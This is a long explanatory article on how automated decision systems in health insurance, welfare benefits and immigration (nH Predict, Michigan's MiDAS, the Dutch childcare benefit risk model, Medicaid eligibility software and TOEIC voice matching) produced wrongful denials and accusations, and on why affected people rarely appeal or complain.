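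Overturn rates also vary with the rules of the appeal. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of the standard prior authorization refusals that patients or doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, where insurers run the plans, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. One company, Centene, overturned its refusals in more than 90% of Medicare Advantage appeals and 54% of HealthCare.gov appeals. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully because every refusal they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

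Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate gives the share of denials that insurers later reversed. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, people appealed 12% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, or about one denial in ten overall. On HealthCare.gov in 2024, insurers reversed one in 950. Most of this gap comes from how often people appealed, so it is weak evidence of which insurers made more mistakes.

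Insurers published the 2025 figures under a 2024 federal rule that requires those in these programmes to report their approval, denial and overturn rates every year. They need to publish only percentages, so readers cannot work out how many refusals went unchallenged. For example, a company that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

Neither dataset separates automated decisions from decisions by staff. KFF notes that insurers already process claims with automated systems that the public knows little about. A bill that a program rejected as a duplicate and a treatment that a doctor judged unnecessary, with or without a program's advice, both count as denials. The data are therefore good evidence of how patients respond to denials, but they don't show whether software makes more mistakes than people.

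### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility for about three weeks in July and then stopped, saying he no longer needed to be there, although his physiotherapist had noted that his muscles were weak. He appealed and lost. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, while further appeals were pending. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit that Buckner joined, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

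The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs, it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care and when she can leave. Potter reports that the insurer Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

Even an accurate estimate can do harm if an insurer treats it as a limit. If the tool correctly predicts the median stay for patients like Lokken, half of them will need longer. A family can still use the estimate to plan when to have a ramp built at home, but if payment stops on the predicted day, those patients lose coverage while they still need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate as a limit, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined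 or dismissed employees who missed that target.

The lawsuit became famous for the claims that appeals reverse 90% of the denials and that only 0.2% of patients appeal. Neither figure is well supported. The complaint gives the 90% "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove, and it calls this reversal rate an "error rate". The 0.2% comes from KFF's data on ACA marketplace plans for 2021, which don't include Medicare Advantage. The 12% appeal rate for prior authorization is probably a better guide, although it too covers more than nursing care.

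The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* also alleges that when a patient persists as far as a hearing before an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually pays or fails to contest the case, so no case reaches the final stage of appeal, after which a patient could go to court. If that is true, the 90% is harder to interpret, because reversals at this stage show that paying a few persistent people is cheap, not that the original denials were wrong. Several of the plaintiffs, including Lokken, lost their appeals, which seems inconsistent with a 90% success rate, but people who won quickly would have less reason to sue.

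Glennette Kell won an appeal and gained little from it. After emergency surgery on her leg in August 2023, her doctor referred her for about three months of nursing care. After two weeks, UnitedHealth said it would stop paying. She appealed to an independent reviewer, who ruled for her on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before. It sent another on 5 October, and this time the reviewer sided with the insurer. She paid about $10,000 herself.

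The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals as a matter of policy. Whatever the reason, repeated denials make appealing less worthwhile for a patient. If each appeal has a 67% chance of success and the chances are independent, a patient has only a 30% chance of winning three in a row, and each win may extend coverage by a couple of weeks. When Kell's doctor referred her to a nursing facility again in November, after another operation, she went home because she expected more denials. If she never asked the insurer to pay, there was no denial to count or appeal.

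UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not decide who gets care. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe the tool as an aid for planning a patient's discharge. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told the trade publication Becker’s that the lawsuit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

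Even by the company's account, coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. An earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying, even if the doctor who makes the decision never sees the prediction. Patients couldn't investigate for themselves whether this led to more denials. The plaintiffs allege that when patients and doctors asked for the nH Predict reports, staff refused, saying the reports were proprietary.

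The court has since made UnitedHealth disclose much more, but the lawsuit has become narrower. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts seven state-law claims in the original case. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of them because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving two claims about the insurance contract. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. Either side could therefore win regardless of whether patients needed more care.

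*Order* (2026), issued on 9 March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and how much the company expected to save on nursing and similar care. The company can withhold the source code, the data and the rules inside the tool. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase is the best evidence so far that something changed, but it can't be put down to nH Predict alone, because naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures as well as its software.

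In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one way to measure the loss is the extra premium that members paid for reviews by clinicians, which they allege UnitedHealth did not provide. This would avoid working out what each denial cost each patient. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to respond with a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess a price that a company has filed with a regulator.

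The court has not yet ruled on whether the case can proceed as a class action, or whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, with the case expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Elkins has since moved one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later. Three plaintiffs who were alive when they joined the case, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull, have since died, according to the list of plaintiffs in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026).

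## Why people on benefits rarely challenge automated decisions

The cost-benefit model applies to people on benefits too, but nearly every downside of a challenge is worse for them than for a patient who disputes a medical bill. The patient mostly risks wasting her time. Someone on benefits may have no income while she waits for an answer, and the office she accuses of a mistake also decides whether she gets next month's payment.

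When a poor claimant's benefits stop, she has to find this week's rent, and an appeal that succeeds in four months comes too late for that. She may also lack the means to appeal. Scott (2026), in *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, notes that online access to benefits requires a working phone, internet, data, digital literacy, time and a service in a language the claimant understands. Many people qualify for benefits because of an illness or disability that also makes paperwork hard. Someone who reads English poorly may not realise that a letter contains a decision with a deadline.

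Immigrants with insecure status may worry that one agency will pass their details to another. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) cites Alsan and Yang's finding that fewer people took up food stamps and subsidised health insurance when immigration enforcement increased. Alsan and Yang studied applications for help rather than complaints, but the same fear is likely to discourage people from appealing when they lose benefits.

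Shame can stop someone from seeing herself as wronged. Raval quotes a report to Congress in which the FTC described "a general reluctance and embarrassment to report fraud" among victims. People accused of committing fraud presumably feel more ashamed. A claimant who half remembers ticking the wrong box may decide that the accusation is fair. Felstiner and colleagues thought this kind of self-blame kept injuries from becoming grievances. Even if she doubts the accusation, she may fear that arguing will lead to a closer look at her file, or a prosecution.

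### Why claimants face more automated checks

People on benefits also go through more of these decisions than other people. Someone who gets food aid and Medicaid has to show that her earnings, household and health still meet the rules, while an employee with a salary and private insurance rarely has to prove her income to anyone. The agency can compare the recipient's answers with records from employers and other agencies, and each comparison can introduce an error.

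US states now have a financial reason to add more checks. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes a federal law under which most states with payment error rates of 6% or more in SNAP, the food aid programme, will have to cover 5 to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought or built software that looks for errors, though officials in all three states say that staff still make the decisions. In three months, Michigan's system reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly.

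The main error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people the state wrongly turned away. A state can therefore lower its rate, and its bill, without reducing wrongful denials. If the people it wrongly turns away don't complain either, little else would draw attention to these mistakes.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle claims and detect fraud. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). The system cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to run without human intervention (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, 2016).

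MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and government agencies. One fault was that it spread a person's income for a quarter evenly across every week. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that the software did this even when the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Suppose a welder named Ray earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The software would assign him $500 for every week, so he would seem to have hidden income in all seven weeks of his claim.

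The software then sent Ray a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave him ten days to reply. One question asked whether he had intentionally provided false information. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. MiDAS delivered the forms to claimants' online benefit accounts, which people who had since found work had little reason to open. In an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the court noted that claimants did not learn why they were suspected and that no human took part in the finding.

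If the system accused a claimant of fraudulently collecting $1,000, the claimant could owe that sum plus a penalty of up to $4,000. The state collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds, Government Technology reports. Some people must have first learned that something was wrong when the state took their money. Risk, a lawyer for accused claimants, told Northern Express that notices surfaced after the 30-day and one-year limits for a review had passed. In most cases, he said, the agency never described the alleged fraud.

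The best-known figure about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. According to the Associated Press (2017), it came from a state review that Congressman Sander Levin had requested, though people sometimes attribute it to the state's Auditor General. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

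A larger review followed, and unlike the health insurance data, it included decisions nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that claimants had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and left 62,784 unchallenged, so people had appealed about 7% of the findings. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unchallenged findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also taken part. The business group SBAM gives the total as 43,928 reversals, or 70% of the unchallenged cases.

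The Auditor General found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. Appealed findings were therefore wrong only somewhat more often than unappealed ones. If the 8% also holds for the 4,955 appeals, claimants contested only about one in ten of the wrongful findings, and anyone who treated silence as acceptance would have missed the rest.

According to the agency, most of the people the review cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A reversal therefore shows that the fraud finding and the penalty were wrong, but the claimant may still have owed money. The 92% of cases outside the 8% include some that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of them were outright reversals. Cases that an investigator saw had a lower reversal rate, perhaps because human review helped, or perhaps only because the software sent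 investigators the more suspicious cases.

The cost-benefit model predicts many appeals at odds this good, but claimants didn't know the odds, and many presumably didn't learn of the accusation in time to appeal. Contesting it was also hard. Deb Fragel, an advocate who accompanied claimants, told FOX 17 that fraud hearings were supposed to be in person, so people took time off work and then sometimes watched the judge dismiss the case. The backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

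Advocates, local television reporters and lawyers exposed the problem, and in autumn 2015 the agency said its staff would start to double-check the system's findings. In April 2016 the Auditor General reported that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17 (2016). The 2017 review led to refunds of $20.8 million.

Damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants filed a class action in 2015, alleging that the agency had violated their right to due process and collected money unlawfully. The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. The state had acknowledged accusing about 40,000 people, but only about 8,100 were on the list of eligible claimants, according to a news report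 in the AI Incident Database. Most of the others were excluded because the settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Claimants harmed in the system's first year therefore lost their share partly because nobody had sued soon enough.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Claimants in Michigan who reached a judge usually won. In the Netherlands, parents who went to court usually lost for years, though the state later accepted that it had wronged them. Gilman (2026) discusses the Dutch case alongside Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, both of which relied on averaged income.

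The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

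The worst harm came from what officials did after a high score, which did not by itself cost anyone money. The tax office read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs was entitled to none of the benefit. Suppose a family received €9,000 towards a bill of €10,000 and had receipts for only €700 of its own €1,000 share. The tax office would have demanded the whole €9,000, while a proportionate rule would have recovered only a small part of it. The office also refused a normal payment plan to families it decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

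Parents objected, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax office could take proportion into account. Before then, a lawyer who advised a parent not to appeal may have been giving sound advice. The low success rate of these appeals does not show whether the demands were fair, because the court applied the same harsh rule as the tax office.

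The tax office told parents little more than that their evidence was insufficient. When some parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, could see a pattern because her husband ran a childminding agency. In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used it, many of them with a second nationality. Fraud investigators had picked out the agency, so this part of the scandal resulted more from human suspicion than from the risk model. The national ombudsman took up the families' complaints and recommended compensation in 2017, but the scandal became widely known only after the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented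 injustice", and blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax office. The government resigned the next month.

Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more for larger losses. About 70,000 people applied before the deadline, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. These figures are an incomplete count of the harm because they include only parents who came forward.

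### Wrongful Medicaid denials

*'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, NPR, July 2026) describes the most recent case, in which state computer systems wrongly refused Medicaid to disabled people. Nobody has yet counted the people harmed. The software decides which category of Medicaid an applicant falls into, and each category has its own income rules. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run such systems.

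Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. According to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, she applied in August 2025 for Freedom to Work, a Medicaid programme for disabled adults with jobs. Medicaid counts only half the earnings of some disabled people. If the limit were $2,000 a month, a disabled applicant earning $3,000 would qualify because only $1,500 would count. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the system failed to register her as disabled and so used the wrong formula, even though the state already had the information.

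The notice Noon received in September said that she was not disabled and gave incorrect income figures. When she called, state workers knew nothing about the programme. She paid for her medicines herself, agreed with her doctor to have fewer appointments, and won approval only in January. She told the reporters that she had wanted to give up more times than she could count. Noon had a lawyer, a career in banking and a letter with errors she could easily recognise, a combination few applicants have.

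A second fault moved people into the wrong kind of cover. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers wrote to a Michigan official that people who had long had Medicaid because of a disability were "being automatically enrolled in Plan First", which covers only family planning and sexual health. These patients still have a Medicaid plan, so they may not discover that it doesn't cover their treatment until they next need it. In Texas in 2023, Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery, was enrolled in a similar limited programme. Texas admits that the enrolment was a mistake but denies that her cover lapsed; her lawyer says it did.

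Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem with decisions about disability, and Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of Medicaid for disabled people. In January 2025 Michigan changed its system to consider all other cover before approving Plan First, though it says this was not to correct errors. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over roughly four years. Wrong denials could explain part of that, but the state points to renewals after the pandemic and to people moving to other categories. Without checking individual files, no one can rule out either explanation.

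Kolosova's organisation, Disability Rights Michigan, hears from perhaps two or three people a month about denials from Freedom to Work. There is no good reason to think that the 7% appeal rate from MiDAS applies here, or that every caller is right, but together those assumptions would imply around 30 to 40 wrongful denials a month.

Other states have sent bad notices too. KFF Health News' *Medicaid ‘Unwinding’ Decried as Biased Against Disabled People* reports that state auditors in Colorado, where Deloitte also manages the system, found problems in 90% of the notices they sampled. In Florida, Fortune (2024) reported that mothers abruptly lost their health cover after giving birth because of a computer fault.

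### Who complains

These cases show that people can stay silent even when errors are widespread, but they don't show which people stay silent. To find out, a researcher needs a list of people who suffered the same harm and a list of those who complained. Raval, an economist at the FTC, had both for nine companies that had faced legal action over consumer fraud. He compared the companies' customer records with complaints to government agencies and to Better Business Bureaus, private organisations that handle consumer disputes.

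Complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35, in a case where over 12 million people lost $40 to $90 each, to about 144, in a case where victims lost around $2,800. People complained far more often when they had lost more, but even in the case with the highest rate, about six in seven did not complain.

Raval then compared neighbourhoods by postcode, adjusting for income, age, education and other characteristics. The ratio of complaints to victims was 61% lower in areas where everyone is black than in areas with no black residents. The equivalent gap for Hispanic residents was 43%. The ratio was 31% higher where median household income was twice as high. These differences can badly mislead an agency that uses complaints to locate fraud. In 2015, complaint rates were only 30 to 40% higher in almost entirely black areas than in areas with no black residents. After Raval corrected for who complains,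 the estimated rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high in the almost entirely black areas.

Raval tested several explanations for the gap, and the results count against some of the barriers described above. The gap remained among victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though it should have shrunk if people in minority areas simply didn't know that they had been cheated or where to complain. In areas with many immigrants, the Hispanic gap disappeared or reversed, although these estimates are imprecise. It should have been largest there if language or fear of immigration enforcement were responsible. Distrust of government didn't seem to explain the gap either, because complaints to the private bureaus showed a similar pattern. Raval thinks a weaker sense of belonging to society may be the cause, but calls the evidence limited.

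Raval's study compares areas, so it can't show which residents complained. It also includes only companies with at least 150 complaints, so it would miss a fraud that produced almost none. More importantly for benefits, the consumers in the study complained to a third party about a company, while a claimant has to complain to the agency that harmed her. Distrust of government and fear of reprisal may therefore matter much more to her than to them.

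Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of fraud victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, usually the seller. Fewer than 3% had complained to any government body, and 4.8% to either the government or a Better Business Bureau. Government records therefore omit most of the victims who complained, as well as all those who didn't.

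Victims with more education complained more often. Latinos complained less than others, but the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall, so Anderson's results support a racial gap less strongly than Raval's do. Surveys don't count frauds that victims never noticed, so the true share of victims who complain is probably lower than surveys suggest.

The closest evidence on harms that involve AI concerns workers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, reviewed 577 entries in the AI Incident Database and found 71 in which an employer's or platform's AI had harmed workers. They recorded whether the workers had relevant expertise, whether they were hard to replace, how they responded, and whether the employer repaired the system, dropped it or paid compensation. They then looked for combinations of these features that tended to go with a fix.

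When software managed people's work, complaining internally succeeded in all three cases where the workers had both expertise and market power. Workers without expertise got a fix in seven of the nine cases where they took legal action, and in two of the three where they protested collectively. This suggests that workers with expertise and market power, such as doctors, can resolve a problem with their employer, while workers without expertise, such as delivery riders, need to go to court. If so, benefit claimants are in a similar position to the riders, except that they can't threaten to leave for a competitor.

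Still, three cases are very few, and employers have little reason to publicise internal complaints that they ignored. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that employers fixed 26% of all incidents, but 43 to 54% of incidents for each of the main types of harm. The database draws on press reports, so it leaves out workers whom no journalist heard about. The study offers a plausible account of how power helps, but not a reliable measure of how much it helps.

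### Whether advocates make up for the silence

Individual silence would matter less if organisations reliably spoke up for the people affected, because one lawsuit or reform can protect thousands of claimants who never did anything. MiDAS is good evidence for this view. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud findings by appealing, while the state's review reversed nearly 44,000 that nobody had appealed. In 2017, the United Auto Workers union, the non-profit Sugar Law Center and several accused claimants also won an agreement that people would be told of an accusation and have time to respond (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017).

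However, the review took more than a lawsuit. A television station ran reports for a year, the Auditor General examined the system, a congressman asked for the cases to be checked, and the governor replaced the agency's leadership. The review finished two years after the period of automatic findings had ended, by which time people had lost wages and tax refunds. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* describes how the ACLU and the National Lawyers Guild also supported Bauserman's claim for damages in the state's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that people could generally recover money for such violations. The ruling did not help claimants whom the time limit had excluded.

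In Tennessee, DiJuana Davis and her children lost their Medicaid in 2019, after the state launched a system built by Deloitte, KFF Health News reported in 2024. She joined a class action filed in 2020, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution.

Michigan made the quickest fix, changing Plan First about four months after the lobbyist's email. The mental health providers he represented saw enough patients to recognise a pattern, and they already had a contact in the health department. Kolosova had less of both advantages. She got Noon her cover but has not been able to meet state officials about the underlying fault, so the next applicant may also need a lawyer.

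Advocates have corrected large errors, but in each case someone could see many files at once and had the money or standing to keep going for years. González Pérez could see many files because her husband's childminding clients all received the same treatment. If those families had used twenty different agencies, she might have seen only one or two of them. Such a person turned up in each case that became public, so we can't tell from those cases how often no one does.

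## What it takes to prove a system wrong: the English-test visa case

Few people appeal against an automated decision, but thousands of foreign students did after the British government accused them of cheating in an English test. They knew about the accusation and had a strong reason to fight it, since they could lose the right to live in the country, but they had difficulty proving that it was wrong.

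The Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC) was one of several tests people could take to support a visa application. The American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) marked it, and private colleges and test centres ran it. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secretly filmed footage from two centres. Stand-ins, known as proxies, took the speaking test for candidates, and staff read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS to find out who else had cheated.

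### From a voice match to a cancelled visa

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that ETS then ran voice recognition software on its recordings of the speaking tests. The software looked for the same voice under different names, which would suggest that a proxy had sat the test for several candidates. It flagged 58,464 (88%) of the 66,471 tests taken between 2011 and 2014.

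Two trained listeners then checked each match separately. They confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the other 42%, where they had at least some doubt. Finally, ETS looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and changed some results to fit it. Nobody at the Home Office could say how many results had been changed. Each test in the UK received one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | UK tests | What the Home Office did |
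|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | ETS was sure that a proxy had spoken | 33,663 (58%) | Cancelled the visa or refused the application, with no chance to resit |
| Questionable | ETS distrusted the result but had weaker evidence, such as many invalid tests at the same centre | 22,476 (39%) | Required a new test and an interview if the person wanted a longer visa |
| Released | ETS accepted the result | 2,222 (4%) | Nothing |

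By February 2017 the Home Office had cancelled or shortened visas, or decided to remove people, in more than 35,000 cases. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) puts the number of cancellations and refusals at over 40,000. Both figures exceed the number of invalid tests, possibly because some people received more than one decision. At least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the country by March 2019, including 2,468 whom the Home Office had forced to leave. Some of the others may have left for unrelated reasons.

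### How many matches were wrong

ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot. It could have run the software on a few hundred recordings of people known to have taken their own tests and counted how many it flagged. Five civil servants flew to the United States in 2014 to look at the process, but none of them knew the technology. The Home Office cancelled visas for two years before it asked an independent expert how often the matches were wrong.

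The *TOEIC Common Documents* from Bindmans, a law firm that represented many of the students, include reports by the two main voice experts. The National Union of Students commissioned Philip Harrison's report, in which he thought the software could have been wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and the human listeners in up to 30%. According to the National Audit Office, his report suggested that up to 2,000 people could have received the wrong label. The figure seems to come from multiplying the two upper limits, which gives 6% of the 33,663 invalid tests. Both listeners had to confirm a match, so the total would fall to about 600 if their mistakes were independent, but two people who hear the same poor recording may well make the same mistake.

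Peter French, the Home Office's expert, estimated in 2016 that far fewer than 1% of the accused were innocent, which would mean fewer than about 340 people. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot with another ETS test. He then reasoned that the listeners must have been strict, because they had rejected 42% of the matches.

That 42% can also support the opposite conclusion. If the software was wrong only 2% of the time, the listeners threw out many correct matches, but if the listeners were usually right, the software was wrong far more often. The scores favour French's reading, since the questionable tests also had suspiciously high marks. But neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither had heard many of the recordings.

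In 2022 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the first level of immigration tribunal, reviewed the evidence in the case *DK and RK*. It accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, or possibly 3%, and called the voice recognition process "overwhelmingly reliable".

A false-positive rate is the share of honest tests that the process wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are innocent also depends on how common cheating was. Suppose a centre ran 500 tests and the false-positive rate was 3%. If proxies took 400 of the tests, the process would wrongly flag 3 of the 100 honest candidates, and nearly everyone it flagged would be guilty. If proxies took only 10, it would wrongly flag about 15 people, and most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

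Most of the invalid results came from centres of the first kind. At 26 centres, more than 60% of the tests were invalid, while 33 centres had no invalid tests. The lack of invalid tests at those 33 centres suggests that false matches were rare, unless the centres were tiny or ETS removed isolated matches when it adjusted results to fit the local pattern.

There is very good evidence of mass cheating that doesn't depend on the software. About 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores that indicated fluent English, compared with 28% of the tests that ETS cleared. By April 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising the fraud. One group in Manchester charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180.

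But a few results are hard to explain by cheating. About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level they would have needed to study in Britain, and it would be odd to pay a proxy who spoke poor English. The Home Office replied that some visas required only a low score, but it had not looked into these cases. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the Home Office had actively checked for innocent people among the accused.

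### What a correct match leaves open

Even a perfect voice match shows only that the same person spoke in several recordings. To prove that a student cheated, the Home Office also needed to show that one of those recordings came from her test and that she knew someone else had taken it for her.

Students who obtained their recordings sometimes heard a stranger's voice. A guilty student would hear this, but so would an innocent one whose name ETS or the test centre had attached to the wrong file. In 2016 experts on both sides said they could not be completely confident in the files, because the recordings had no original time, date and location stamps. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had accused him over a test in Leicester, but that he had taken his in London and had bank records showing he was there that day. Officials replied that a proxy could still have taken the test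 for him.

The students' lawyers also described a fraud in which the candidate could be innocent. A centre could run the test on two sets of computers, one in the exam room and one in a hidden room full of proxies, and send ETS only the proxies' recordings. An honest candidate would sit the test and pass without noticing the switch. The Home Office would then be wrong to conclude that the student had cheated, even though the software had correctly identified the voice as a proxy's.

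In *Varkey & Joseph* (2024), the Upper Tribunal considered this argument in the case of Mr Varkey, a nurse from India with a degree in English literature. In another English test, he had failed the reading but repeatedly met the required standard in speaking, so he seemed to have little reason to hire someone to speak for him. The judges nevertheless found that he had cheated. They accepted that the two-room fraud was possible but thought it improbable, because most of the known methods required the candidate's cooperation.

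The tribunal's reasoning is sensible as a judgement about most candidates, but it does little to help an innocent one. If one candidate in fifty was innocent, all the innocent candidates would face the same unfavourable odds, and judges who always followed those odds would find against every one of them. Lewis (2018), in *Preparing and Presenting ETS Applications*, quotes a warning from the Court of Appeal that cheating on a huge scale does not mean that everyone who took the test cheated.

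### Getting the recording and getting a hearing

ETS did not release recordings at first. It told one student that it had destroyed his results after two years. Later it gave people short clips on request, but not the complete recordings in their original format, which might have shown when and where they were made. A student who wanted to test the match needed the clip, a voice expert and, if the voice wasn't hers, a computer expert who could trace how the file had reached ETS. The charity Migrant Voice told the National Audit Office that some students had spent more than £40,000 on their cases.

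Many also had no ordinary way to appeal. The Immigration Act 2014 abolished international students' right to appeal against a refusal of permission to stay. Some people whose cases fell under the old rules could appeal only after leaving Britain. From abroad, they had to find a British lawyer, collect statements from witnesses in another country, and persuade a judge of their honesty without appearing in person. Courts accepted this arrangement in 2015. In December 2017, after thousands had left, the Court of Appeal ruled that it did not protect people's rights, because a judge needed to hear them speak.

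Students who stayed could ask for judicial review, which examines whether a decision was lawful. They could also claim that removal would breach their human rights, and appeal if the Home Office refused the claim. In these appeals, tribunals first required the Home Office to produce enough evidence to raise the question of cheating. The student then had to offer a plausible innocent explanation. If she did, the Home Office had to show that cheating was still more likely than not.

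In 2016 the Upper Tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the voice evidence and held that it passed the first step only narrowly. In 2022 it decided the evidence was amply sufficient and that a mere denial was very unlikely to succeed. A student's chances could therefore depend on when her case reached a judge. The legal burden stayed on the Home Office throughout, but in practice the student had to explain a recording she might not have made, from a test she had taken up to ten years earlier.

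By March 2019, people with invalid results had won 2,664 first-level appeals and lost 3,399. Like the insurers' overturn rates, this 44% success rate is not an error rate. Many won because of family life in Britain, and in one month of 2018 nearly all the successful appellants had a British spouse or child. The Home Office examined its first 385 defeats and found that in 17% the appellant had shown that they took the test honestly, and in another 57% it had failed to prove cheating. It then stopped analysing the reasons, so nobody knows how often judges believed the appellants who won later.

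### The case since 2019

The BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) raised new doubts, and the case now has an entry in the AI Incident Database. In 2024, ten years after the accusations, 23 former students who had won their appeals asked for a joint compensation scheme. The Home Office called this "too soon", according to The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024).

Some former students then faced the same accusation again when they sued for damages. The Home Office argued in its defence that they had committed fraud after all, relying on the Upper Tribunal's later view of the evidence, which was more favourable to the Home Office. In June 2026 the High Court ruled on the cases of three men. *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, published by Garden Court Chambers, where two of the men's barristers practise, reports that the Home Office may not repeat the allegation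 against the two who had won at a tribunal. The third, Mosaraf Hossain, never had a tribunal ruling because the Home Office withdrew its decision against him just before the hearing. His application failed, so the Home Office can still argue in court that he cheated.

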